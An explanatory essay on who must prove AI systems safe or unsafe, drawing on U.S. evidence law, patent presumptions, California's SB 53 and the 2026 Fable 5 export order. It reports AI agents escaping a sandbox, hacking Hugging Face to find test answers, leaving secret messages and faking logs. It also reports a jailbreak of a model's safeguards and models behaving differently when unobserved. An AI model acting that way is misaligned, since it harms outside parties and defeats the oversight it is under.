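# Who must prove that an AI system is safe or unsafe: burden-shifting rules in law and AI policy

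## What a burden of proof decides

A burden of proof is a legal rule that determines who must establish a disputed fact. It matters most when the evidence leaves the fact in doubt, because the court or agency must still decide, and the party with the burden loses. The same problem arises in regulating artificial intelligence. Tests of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, can leave it unclear whether a model would help someone cause severe harm, and someone may have to decide whether to release it before the doubt is resolved. The burden could fall on the developer, meaning the company that trains and releases the model; on the regulator; or on affected parties, meaning people and organisations that the model has harmed or may harm but that neither built it nor regulate it.

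Suppose a developer wants to release a new model, and an association of water utilities objects that it would help attackers break into the computers that control pumps and valves. A hearing officer at a government agency has the results of two tests. In one, the model got into a simulated utility network with little human help. In the other, amateurs who had the model got no further than amateurs who had only a search engine and published hacking tools. The officer considers both tests competent, cannot reconcile them and regards the evidence as evenly balanced. The outcome then depends on who had the burden of proof. The release goes ahead if the utilities had to prove that the model is dangerous, and stops if the developer had to prove that it is safe.

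The burden of proof changed the outcome in the dispute behind the U.S. Supreme Court's *Schaffer v. Weast* (2005). The parents of Brian Schaffer, a boy with learning disabilities, argued that a Maryland school district had offered him an inadequate education plan, and they wanted the district to pay for his private school. An administrative law judge called the evidence close, held that the parents had the burden and ruled for the district. After a federal court placed the burden on the district, the same judge reconsidered the case, found the evidence in "equipoise" (evenly balanced) and ruled for the parents. The Supreme Court put the burden back on the parents because they were the side asking for relief.

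The Court cautioned that "very few cases will be in evidentiary equipoise". Exact ties are probably rare, but the party with the burden also loses when the evidence is too thin to convince anyone. That may happen more often than a tie when nobody has yet used a model outside a laboratory.

### Producing evidence and persuading

Lawyers long confused two different duties by calling both the "burden of proof", as the U.S. Supreme Court recounted in *Director, Office of Workers' Compensation Programs v. Greenwich Collieries* (1994). The burden of production is the duty to put forward enough evidence on a point for the decision-maker to consider it. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the decision-maker, and whoever bears it loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. Massachusetts judges distinguished the two as early as 1833. In their account, the burden of proof proper stays with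 the party whose case requires the fact, but the duty to produce evidence can pass to the other side once that party has offered enough initial evidence.

Suppose the utilities start with both burdens. If they file only a letter saying that they are worried, they have not met the burden of production, and the officer can dismiss the objection without asking the developer for anything. If they submit the simulated break-in, they have met that burden. They may also have a prima facie case, a first showing strong enough that the other side must answer it or risk losing. The developer now has a reason to submit its own study. Once it does, the officer weighs all the evidence, and only the burden of persuasion still matters. The utilities have carried that burden from the start, so they lose if the evidence is balanced, even though they made a respectable case.

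A proposal to "shift the burden of proof to developers" can mean two different things. If only the burden of production shifts, the developer must open its files and run or disclose some tests. If the burden of persuasion shifts as well, the developer also loses the dispute if the tests are inconclusive.

### Two theories of presumptions

Legislators often move a burden with a rebuttable presumption, a conclusion that follows by law from a proven fact until the other side disproves it. The fact or finding that moves the burden is called the trigger. In the invented case, a statute might provide that any model which breaks into a simulated utility network without human help counts as a substantial help to attackers unless someone shows otherwise. The utilities would then need to prove only the break-in, and the substantial help would be presumed. How much the developer must do to rebut the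 presumption depends on which of two American theories the statute follows.

Under the theory that lawyers associate with the evidence scholar James Thayer, a presumption shifts only the burden of production. The developer has to offer evidence from which a reasonable person could conclude that the model gives no substantial help, such as the comparison of the two groups of amateurs. The presumption then disappears, even if the officer doesn't believe the evidence, which is why critics call this the "bursting bubble" theory. The utilities must still persuade the officer that the model gives substantial help, so the release goes ahead if the evidence is evenly balanced. Under the rival theory, named after Edmund Morgan, the presumption also shifts the burden of persuasion. The developer then has to convince the officer that the model gives no substantial help, and the release stops if the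 evidence is evenly balanced.

Congress considered both theories, and a third, before it enacted *Rule 301* of the Federal Rules of Evidence in 1975. The advisory committee's draft followed Morgan because the committee thought Thayer's bursting-bubble theory gave presumptions too "slight and evanescent" an effect. The House of Representatives thought this draft went too far and chose a middle course, in which a presumption would survive contrary evidence and the jury would weigh it as evidence. The Senate committee objected that jurors would have to treat as evidence a fact for which they had heard no evidence, and pointed out that California had repealed a similar rule after 93 troublesome years. The Senate's version became law. It gives the opposing party "the burden of producing evidence to rebut the presumption" but leaves the burden of persuasion where it was. A textbook chapter, *Federal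 Rule 301*, reports that courts and commentators read this as essentially Thayer's view, and notes that Congress can still adopt a Morgan presumption by statute.

Even in the Thayer version, the underlying fact still counts as evidence after the presumption is gone. Under the rule that Congress adopted, if the opponent offers no contrary evidence, the judge tells the jury that it may presume the conclusion. If the opponent does offer some, the judge can no longer say that, but may still tell the jury that it can infer the conclusion from the underlying fact. So the developer's study would remove the presumption, but the jury could still consider the break-in and decide how much it proves.

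A legal system does not have to apply one theory to every presumption. Florida's code contains both kinds of presumption, according to The Evidence Code, a trial lawyer's online guide.

American legislatures have long placed presumptions on the operators of dangerous machines. The notes to the Federal Rules of Evidence describe a Mississippi statute that made an injury from a running train prima facie evidence of the railroad's negligence. The Supreme Court upheld it in 1910 because it only required the railroad to produce some evidence, and because the injury was rationally connected to the presumed negligence. In 1929 the Court struck down a Georgia statute that made the railroad prove it had taken ordinary care. The notes describe the two decisions as hard to reconcile. They express doubt that the second would have been decided the same way when the notes were written, and cite a 1959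 decision in which the Court readily accepted a state rule requiring an insurer to prove that a death was suicide. Under the notes' interpretation, the Constitution lets a legislature shift the burden of persuasion in a civil case.

### A presumption that shifts persuasion: patented processes

Patent law provides an example of the stronger kind. The owner of a patent that covers only a way of making a product may see a suspicious product on sale but be unable to see inside the factory. The Senate report on the relevant legislation refers to "the great difficulties a patentee may have" in proving which process a foreign manufacturer used. The Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, quoted the report in *Syngenta Crop Protection, LLC v. Willowood, LLC*.

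Congress responded in 1988 with section 295 of Title 35 (U.S. Code, 2021). The law presumes that a maker used the patented process if the court finds that there is a substantial likelihood the product came from that process, and that the patent owner made a reasonable effort to discover the process actually used but could not. The party denying it then has "the burden of establishing" the contrary, which is a burden of persuasion and goes further than Rule 301.

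Failure to meet the second condition can keep the burden from shifting. In the Federal Circuit's *Nutrinova Nutrition Specialties and Food Ingredients GmbH v. International Trade Commission* (2000), a sweetener company had tested imported samples from China and found the high sulfate levels that its patented process leaves behind. The Chinese manufacturer handed over documents late and at first refused an inspection. When Nutrinova's staff finally toured the plant, they found freshly painted walls and suspected that the plant had recently been converted. But the samples they took there had little sulfate and a good deal of fluoride, which pointed to a different process. The judge concluded that laboratory tests could reveal how the plant made its sweetener. Nutrinova had therefore not shown that it was unable to find out, so the burden of proof stayed with the company, and it lost.

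The burden did move in another case, described in *“Competing Patents” Not Sufficient to Confer DJ Jurisdiction* (2011), from the law firm Finnegan. The maker of a bodybuilding supplement had to prove that its product was not made with a competitor's patented methods. It never explained how its own process differed, and it lost on that point without a trial. Such cases are uncommon. *Section 295’s Potent but Overlooked Remedy in Process Patent Cases* (IPWatchdog, 2020) counts only 47 decisions citing Section 295 in 32 years, and attributes this partly to how hard the section's conditions are to meet. Even a strong burden-shifting rule may seldom apply if it has strict conditions.

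Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros*, want courts to apply this approach to AI developers in copyright cases. If a court has found that one model's training infringed copyright, and a later model derives mainly from the first model's outputs, they would have the law presume that the later model is tainted too. Under Rule 301, the later model's developer would then have to produce evidence of a clean training history. Mukherjee and Chang argue that this is not enough, because the developer alone holds the training records. They would require the developer to persuade the court as well, and they cite section 295 as precedent.

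Courts do not always accept the argument, common in the debate on AI, that the burden of proof should fall on the party that holds the evidence. Brian Schaffer's parents argued that their school district should bear the burden because it knew far more than they did about its own programmes. The U.S. Supreme Court called this their most plausible argument but rejected it, because Congress had addressed the imbalance by letting parents inspect all the school's records on their child and obtain an independent evaluation at public expense. The water utilities would have similar protection if they had a right to see the developer's test results and have an outside laboratory examine the model. They might fairly keep the burden if they had that access, but the case for moving it to the developer is much stronger if they don't.

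### What it means to prove something

The standard of proof sets how convinced the decision-maker must be. In American civil cases, the usual standard is the preponderance of the evidence, or more likely than not. Courts use this default because it divides the risk of error roughly equally between the two sides, as the U.S. Supreme Court explained in *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera* (2025). They require "clear and convincing evidence" only in special situations, such as when a statute demands it or when the government wants to take away someone's citizenship or parental rights. Criminal courts require proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

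None of these standards requires certainty. A developer that has to prove its model safe must convince the decision-maker, to the required degree, of a stated proposition, such as that the model gives attackers no substantial help beyond the tools they already have. It does not have to rule out every conceivable misuse. The wording of the proposition can matter as much as the standard, because evidence can support a claim of "no substantial help" but not one of "no help to anyone, ever." Proving a negative is not hopeless in itself, since a manufacturer under section 295 can prove that it did not use a patented process by documenting the process it did use. A developer has a harder task because it would have to account for uses that nobody has tried.

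The effect of moving the burden of persuasion also depends on the standard of proof. Under "more likely than not", moving the burden changes the result only when the evidence is evenly balanced, but under a stricter standard it changes many more results. If the hearing officer thinks the model is only somewhat more likely to be safe than dangerous, the release stops when the developer must show safety by clear and convincing evidence, and goes ahead when the utilities must show danger by the same standard. The Supreme Court's remark that ties are rare therefore matters much less wherever a legislature sets a high standard.

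Still, putting the burden on the better-informed party does not automatically raise the standard of proof. In *E.M.D. Sales*, a food distributor had to prove that its sales staff fell outside the overtime rules. The workers asked for the clear-and-convincing standard, partly because employers control much of the evidence. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously refused. It noted that the ordinary standard applies in discrimination cases, where employers also hold most of the evidence.

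### Before release and after harm

The question of who must prove what arises both before a model is released and after harm occurs. Before release, a regulator deciding whether to permit the model must rely on a forecast. After harm, a court deciding on compensation or an agency considering a recall can investigate what happened. *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* (Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues, 2022), a study from the European Commission's research centre, makes the same distinction. It argues that safety rules reduce the risk in advance but cannot exclude harm, so victims also need a route to compensation.

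Before release, the dispute is usually between the developer and the regulator. Affected parties may not yet know that the model will affect them, and the water utilities in the invented case are unusual in taking part. In these disputes, a law's structure can determine who has the burden of proof even if its text doesn't specify this. In formal hearings under the U.S. Administrative Procedure Act, the party proposing an order has the burden unless a statute provides otherwise. The U.S. Supreme Court enforced that default strictly in *Greenwich Collieries*. The Department of Labor had a practice of deciding claims in favour of injured workers when the evidence was evenly balanced, and a coal miner of 31 years had won black lung benefits as a result. The Court held that the practice unlawfully placed the burden of persuasion on the party opposing the claim. By the same logic, a developer that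 needs a licence is asking for an order and must make the case for it. If developers may release freely unless the agency obtains a prohibition, the agency must make the case against release.

A rule separate from the burden of proof decides what happens while a dispute is pending. In a special education dispute, for example, the child stays in the existing placement until the hearing is over. In a dispute over an AI model, the side that benefits from the interim rule has less reason to hurry, and in a fast-moving market a delay of several months could matter more to a developer than the final ruling.

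After harm occurs, the dispute is usually between an affected party and the developer. Suppose the agency allowed the release, an attacker later used the model to help shut down a pumping station, and the utility that owns the station sues. The utility no longer has to show that the model could help attackers in general, but it may have to show that the model helped this attacker and that the help made a difference. What else it must prove depends on the kind of liability, as Fernández Llorca and colleagues explain for claims over products. Under fault-based liability, the victim must show that the defendant caused the damage intentionally or negligently. Under product liability, as European law understands it, the victim must show a defect and that the defect caused the damage, but not fault. Under strict liability for dangerous activities, the victim need only show that the risk for which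 the defendant is responsible has materialized.

Fault or defect in an AI system can be hard to prove even after an injury has occurred. Fernández Llorca and colleagues examined cases involving cleaning robots, delivery drones and robots in education, assuming a cooperative defendant who supplies documentation, training data and logs. They argue that even with this material, an expert could struggle to establish fault or defect and connect it to the injury, because AI systems can be opaque and unpredictable and rely on statistical associations that need not reflect causes. They conclude that legislators should lighten the victim's burden of proof.

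The two decisions can also have different outcomes. A developer may have satisfied the regulator on the evidence available before release and still lose to the utility, because the court is deciding a different question and has new evidence from the attack. A recall shares features with both cases. An agency that wants the model withdrawn after the attack is again the party asking for an order, and must again predict what the model will do if it stays in use, but it now has evidence from an attack that stopped a pumping station.

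## The view that whoever alleges danger must prove it

Many American writers on technology policy would leave the burden of proof with those who allege danger. In their view, a company may release a product until someone shows that it is dangerous. The policy analyst Adam Thierer popularised this position in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), which argues that experiments with new technologies should generally be "permitted by default". The state may still intervene if someone makes a compelling case that an invention will cause serious harm.

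The argument rests partly on liberty. People do not ordinarily need an official's approval to write, build or sell things, so anyone who wants to restrict them must justify the restriction. Thierer adds that nobody can foresee everything a new technology will do. People discover its uses and faults by trying it, and a policy that guards against every imagined disaster also prevents unforeseen benefits. When someone is hurt, the courts can order compensation under existing law.

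In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will change society gradually, as electricity did, because people and organisations take years to adapt to a new tool. They distrust policies that restrict models because of speculative risks, meaning risks that researchers don't yet know exist at all. They include catastrophes caused by AI systems with unintended aims among these risks, and would respond with research and better defences. They also argue that a model often cannot distinguish a harmful request from a harmless one. The same request can produce a marketing email or a phishing email, so they would put much of the defence where attacks arrive, such as in email filters. If they are right, tests of the model alone often cannot show whether it is safe, and a developer who had to prove safety before release might never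 succeed.

Keeping a useful system off the market also deprives people of its benefits, and the cost of complying with safety rules can fall hardest on small companies. OpenAI told Governor Gavin Newsom of California in 2025 that large firms could absorb such costs but "early-stage teams often cannot". The company has since asked California for stricter rules. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, quotes Darren Kimura, the head of a company that sells AI control systems, who thinks the new rules could protect OpenAI from competitors but may also be necessary.

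Holders of this view also fear arbitrary power. An official who can block a release until the developer disproves a vaguely stated danger can block almost anyone, and can favour friends or punish critics. If the official has to name the danger and prove it, a court can check the decision.

Supporters of light regulation disagree about disclosure. Loesel's *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (2026) recounts that the Trump administration began by repealing an order that made leading laboratories share safety test results with the government, a requirement the president counted among his predecessor's "radical practices". The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by contrast, considers mandatory disclosure a better first step than detailed rules, which it says cannot keep up with the technology.

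### Where American law already works this way

Under ordinary negligence law, the injured party bears the burden of proof. Everyone, including AI developers, has a duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, 2024). A utility that sued an AI developer over a disabled pumping station would have to show that the developer breached this duty and that the breach caused the damage, which can be hard when the developer holds the evidence. Courts impose strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, for a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area, but they hesitate to add to the list. Van der Merwe and colleagues think strict liability may suit some AI cases, but warn that it could discourage developers from work whose benefits go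 largely to other people.

California's main law on frontier models, SB 53, also leaves developers free to release them, but it requires disclosure. Newsom signed it in 2025, a year after he vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, SB 1047 would have required frontier developers to determine whether their products could cause mass death or cripple public infrastructure, and to undergo annual outside audits.

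AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, reproduces the text of the law. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping control.

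The large developers must publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators by the time they release a new model. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, they must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the office within 15 days of discovering it, and must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

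None of these duties sets a required level of safety. Each developer defines its own thresholds, and the law gives the state no power to stop a release. A company could publish a finding that its model poses a serious risk and release the model the same day, if its own framework allowed it. Each violation, such as failing to report an incident or breaking the company's own framework, carries a maximum penalty of $1 million. Legislators had reduced the maximum from $10 million, according to a California State Assembly bill analysis. Only the state's Attorney General can sue, and as plaintiff would ordinarily have to prove the violation.

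New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 also rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. Both define a critical safety incident exactly as California does (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*), so any gap in that definition affects all three states.

### SB 53's first year

The gap became visible in July 2026, seven months after SB 53 took effect. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack and had switched off the filters that normally stop them. It confined the models to a sandbox, a computing environment whose only link to the internet was a service that fetched software packages. The models exploited an unknown flaw in that service, moved through OpenAI's network to a machine with internet access, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts openly available AI models, to look for the answers to the test.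 Mission Local reports that about 700 AI agents (copies of the models working on their own) took part in the attack.

An official from the Office of Emergency Services told legislators in August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The law lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and three require actual harm, such as an injury or a realised catastrophe. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, but only if this happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

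Journalists and lawyers interpret the fourth category differently. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena doubt this, because OpenAI designed the test to elicit hacking inside the sandbox, not an attack on a real company. The statute's wording supports their reading. They expect the requirement of increased catastrophic risk to be the hardest to satisfy. When they wrote in July, the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.

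In late August, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research reported that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs. This strengthens the case that the agents deceived OpenAI, but it emerged only after the state official had testified, and only because OpenAI let the two organisations investigate. A duty to report deception is of limited use if nobody outside the company can tell whether deception occurred. Even a mandatory report would have needed to include little more than the date, a short description and the reasons the incident qualified for reporting.

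Anthropic and Meta later disclosed that their systems had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers, and Reuters linked OpenAI to the hijacking of a German website in May. SB 53 didn't cover those incidents either, according to Mission Local. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" with the law.

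*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, defends the law as a way to generate evidence for later policy. The law relies on companies to design and disclose their safety practices and on government bodies to check their claims. In the first year, the checking lagged well behind, and the state's first public summary of incident reports is not due until January 2027.

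### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The federal government showed in June 2026 that it could remove a model from the market without any AI safety statute. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. A week later Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, both built on the same underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations for defensive work.

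A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had informed the government about Fable's release several times without hearing an objection (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). Two days after the release, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about a report by its researchers, who had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. According to a source at Anthropic, officials gave the company 90 minutes on the afternoon of Friday 12 June to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without further details. Anthropic did not comply.

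The Commerce Department's letter barred foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own employees, from using either model without a licence. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company complained that the letter did not specify the security concern.

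The government did not publish the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the Commerce Department can privately inform a company that certain exports need a licence, and that it has often used such "is-informed" letters for sales of chipmaking equipment to China. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter relied on a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and on a regulation about an "unacceptable risk" that an item will reach foreign military intelligence. The department had never used these grounds to restrict every foreigner in every country. It had also said in three advisory opinions that remote access to cloud software was not an export.

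The administration and Anthropic disagreed about what the bypass proved. In FOX Business's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, officials said that Anthropic had not taken their concerns seriously and that the bypass gave access to the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model. Anthropic replied that the bypass essentially consisted of asking Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix the flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws. Amazon's researchers had also obtained code that exploited one flaw, and all eight of the other models that Anthropic named could produce such code too. Anthropic shared Amazon's report with Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, who told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with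 its contents.

Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that this bypass gave attackers nothing new, but weaker evidence that Fable 5 was safe. Anthropic thought that someone would probably eventually find a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of blocked abilities. The underlying model could hack better than all but the most skilled human experts, so officials could reasonably have worried about the next bypass even if this one was trivial. They did not publish evidence for that concern.

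On 26 June the department sent a second letter allowing certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. According to a letter described in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed to keep its commitments.

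Anthropic had also trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The Commerce Department's own testing centre, CAISI, examined both the old and new safeguards. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that the safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

### What the government had to prove

Nothing on the public record shows that the government had to prove its case to anyone outside the executive branch before the models went offline. The department decided for itself whether the risk was unacceptable. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the letter and did not need to. He said the decision rested on the government's evaluation of the risks and, when pressed about the bureau's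 own analysis, pointed to CAISI. The government may have had good evidence. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave the finding some factual basis, although the firm found no precedent for so broad a restriction.

The letter also moved the burden of proof to Anthropic. The company had been free to release Fable 5 without permission, but now it needed a licence and had to satisfy the department, which took more than two weeks. An American customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. As the plaintiff, it would ordinarily have had to show that the order was unlawful.

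Critics of licensing saw the episode as confirming the danger of arbitrary power. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the executive order created an involuntary licensing regime in practice. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result "an arbitrary, post-hoc system". Anthropic instead concluded that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in statute and "grounded in technical facts".

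The episode is also a problem for supporters of permissionless innovation. Just Security argues that without broader safety rules, the Commerce Department may have no alternative to private, one-off orders. Officials with no regular legal way to prove a danger and act on it are likely to use whatever powers they have. Kessler told the committee that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they stayed out of the voluntary scheme. The administration reportedly completed the framework for that scheme in August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

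### Can outsiders get the evidence?

The main objection to making critics prove danger is that they cannot see the evidence they would need. Supporters of the rule reply that transparency laws and independent evaluators can supply it. The Fable 5 dispute partly supports this reply. Amazon's researchers found the bypass soon after the release, and within weeks outside experts and government testers had examined the claim. But Amazon has expertise that few affected parties could match. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) also argues that the order weakened the evidence base by cutting off foreign safety institutes.

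The reply is much weaker for models that a company has not released. Hugging Face detected and stopped the July attack without help, but the public didn't learn that OpenAI's models were responsible until OpenAI said so, five days after Hugging Face's disclosure. OpenAI also set the terms of the outside investigation. METR and Redwood could examine only 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had noticed irregularities in May, and they agreed not to investigate how well its safeguards had worked.

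Employees could fill some of the gap, and SB 53 makes it easier for them to win a retaliation case. Once an employee shows that whistleblowing more likely than not contributed to the retaliation, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. This protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Late amendments narrowed eligibility, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025).

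California has begun to build up independent auditing. According to Moses's *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (2026), SB 813 creates a class of state-approved verifiers and AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors from 2029, but neither law requires a developer to hire one. In November 2026 the state went further and recommended mandatory independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, and a power to order emergency shutdowns (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). These recommendations don't yet bind anyone.

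For now, SB 53 makes it easier to show that a developer broke a promise than that its model is dangerous. A critic can compare a developer's conduct with its published framework, but the developer chooses the tests, writes the summaries and may redact them to protect trade secrets or security. Incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law. Arnold and Llerena would extend reporting to unexpected events and security failures that have not yet hurt anyone, and would give agencies the power to investigate. That would help regulators more than affected parties, who would still depend on what an agency chose to share. SB 53 gives the water utilities far less access to evidence than the parents in *Schaffer* had.

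## The view that developers must prove safety before release

If critics cannot see the evidence they need, one answer is to place the burden of proof on the party that has it. On this view, a developer may not release a frontier model until it has persuaded a regulator that the risks are acceptably low. In the invented dispute with the water utilities, the model would stay off the market.

The argument rests partly on fairness. The developer chooses to build the model and earns the revenue, while much of the risk falls on people who have no say. A water utility cannot protect itself by refusing to buy a model that attackers can use. The developer also knows the model best, because it has the training records and the unpublished test results. In *Schaffer*, the Supreme Court declined to place the burden of proof on one side just because it knew more, but the parents in that case had access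 to records that the utilities lack.

Money also cannot repair every harm. A court can make a negligent developer pay for a ruined pumping station, but it cannot compensate the dead. A company whose model helped someone start an epidemic would run out of money long before it had paid the survivors, and lawsuits deter too little when the possible damage exceeds what the company owns. Fines may not deter much better. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues that rich technology firms often treat fines as an item in the annual budget, whereas a drug company that fails to satisfy the U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cannot sell its drug.

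The size of the possible harm matters for the burden of proof. Suppose that releasing a dangerous model would do 99 times as much damage as holding back a safe one. Holding a model back is then the better choice whenever it has more than a 1% chance of being dangerous. A rule that required critics to show that a model is more likely than not to be dangerous would allow the release of one with a 40% chance of being dangerous. The weakness of this argument is that the ratio of 99 is invented. Nobody knows the real ratio, and people who expect great benefits from AI would put it much lower.

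### From evaluations to "affirmative safety"

In a 2023 online post, the policy researcher Akash Wasil argued that developers should have to supply evidence that a model is safe before releasing it, and that a government body, or one the government had approved, should review that evidence. He cited the FDA as a precedent but did not put the chance of getting such a system, and running it well, above 50%. Some people who worked on dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model has an ability that could cause severe harm, thought that a company should be free to release a model if the testers found nothing wrong. Wasil objected that this left a small team of testers to prove that a model was dangerous.

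In *Affirmative safety*, Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024) worked out what the rule would involve. They use "affirmative safety" to mean positive evidence that a developer understands its system and keeps the risks below set limits. A lack of clear evidence of danger is not enough.

The regulator would first list the kinds of harm that matter and set the highest acceptable probability for each. As illustrations, Wasil and colleagues suggest 1 in 100,000 for a major global security risk from AI-enabled biological weapons, and the same for AI systems escaping human control. They suggest 1 in 10,000 for a widespread, significant increase in discrimination and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock. They borrow the approach from industries such as nuclear power, where designers of American reactors must show that a reactor would suffer core damage less than once in 10,000 years.

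The AI limits would need more detail before a regulator could apply them. The reactor limit is a rate over time, but the paper does not specify whether its AI limits apply per model, per company or per year. If each release carried a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophe and the industry made 50 releases a year, the yearly risk would be about 1 in 2,000. The paper also does not set a standard of proof for how sure a regulator must be that the risk is below 1 in 100,000. Wasil's post had mentioned proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

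The developer would then file its evidence, some of it about the model's behaviour, such as the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Wasil and colleagues also suggest "sandwiching" experiments. In these, a novice gives a model feedback while it learns a task, and an expert then checks whether the model has learned the task or only how to give answers that look right to the novice.

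Good behaviour in tests is weak evidence if a model behaves differently when nobody is checking, so the developer would also have to show that it understands the model's internal workings. For example, it might receive 100 models that give identical answers in a test and have to identify, without relying on those answers, an unknown number that ignore instructions when they detect that the evaluator is inattentive. A regulator could also ask for evidence about how the developer built the system, ideally a mathematical guarantee that it will stay within certain bounds. Wasil and colleagues acknowledged that research on model internals had not yet produced findings that would meaningfully strengthen the case for a system's safety, and that there were few formal guarantees for frontier systems. A developer in 2024 would therefore have had to rely mainly on behavioural evidence, and whether such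 evidence can ever prove safety is a separate question.

The file would also cover the company itself. The developer would have to show that the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, would be hard to steal. It would also have to show that it could respond to a sudden emergency, perhaps with a "kill switch" that lets the government halt a dangerous experiment. As an example of how to assess whether managers take safety seriously, Wasil and colleagues point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose expert teams observe work at nuclear plants, review documents and interview staff.

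Finally, a regulator would review all this and decide whether the developer was managing the risks well enough. The U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology's framework for managing AI risks advises companies to stop developing and deploying a system whose risks are unacceptable. But the framework is voluntary and does not specify how much risk is too much. Under Wasil and colleagues' proposal, a regulator would set that limit and require companies to stay within it.

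Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) brought the argument to a wider scientific audience in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, which *Science* published in May 2024. They reject the assumption that coming models are "safe unless proven unsafe". They argue that tests can sometimes reveal a dangerous capability but cannot reliably rule one out, because a model that fails a task in the laboratory may manage it in a slightly different setting or after further improvement. They propose that developers submit a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Governments would set the risk limits, pay experts to assess the safety case, run their own tests and hold the developer liable if its claims proved false.

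Bengio and colleagues also support the rule because governments may not be able to build testing expertise quickly. This is only partly convincing, since officials who cannot test a model well may also struggle to find flaws in a long technical argument that it is safe. Their political argument is more convincing. They argue that people who disagree about how fast AI will advance can still agree on the rule, because models with limited capabilities are easier to show to be safe, so the rule would place little burden on developers if progress stalls.

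### Who has to persuade whom in later proposals

Since 2025, campaigners, companies and legislators have made demands that sound alike but allocate the burden of proof differently. The developer bears the burden of persuasion only under demands that would keep a model off the market when the evidence is inconclusive.

The strictest demand is the October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, published in full in the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all mental work. The ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported that more than 50,000 people had signed, including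 five Nobel laureates.

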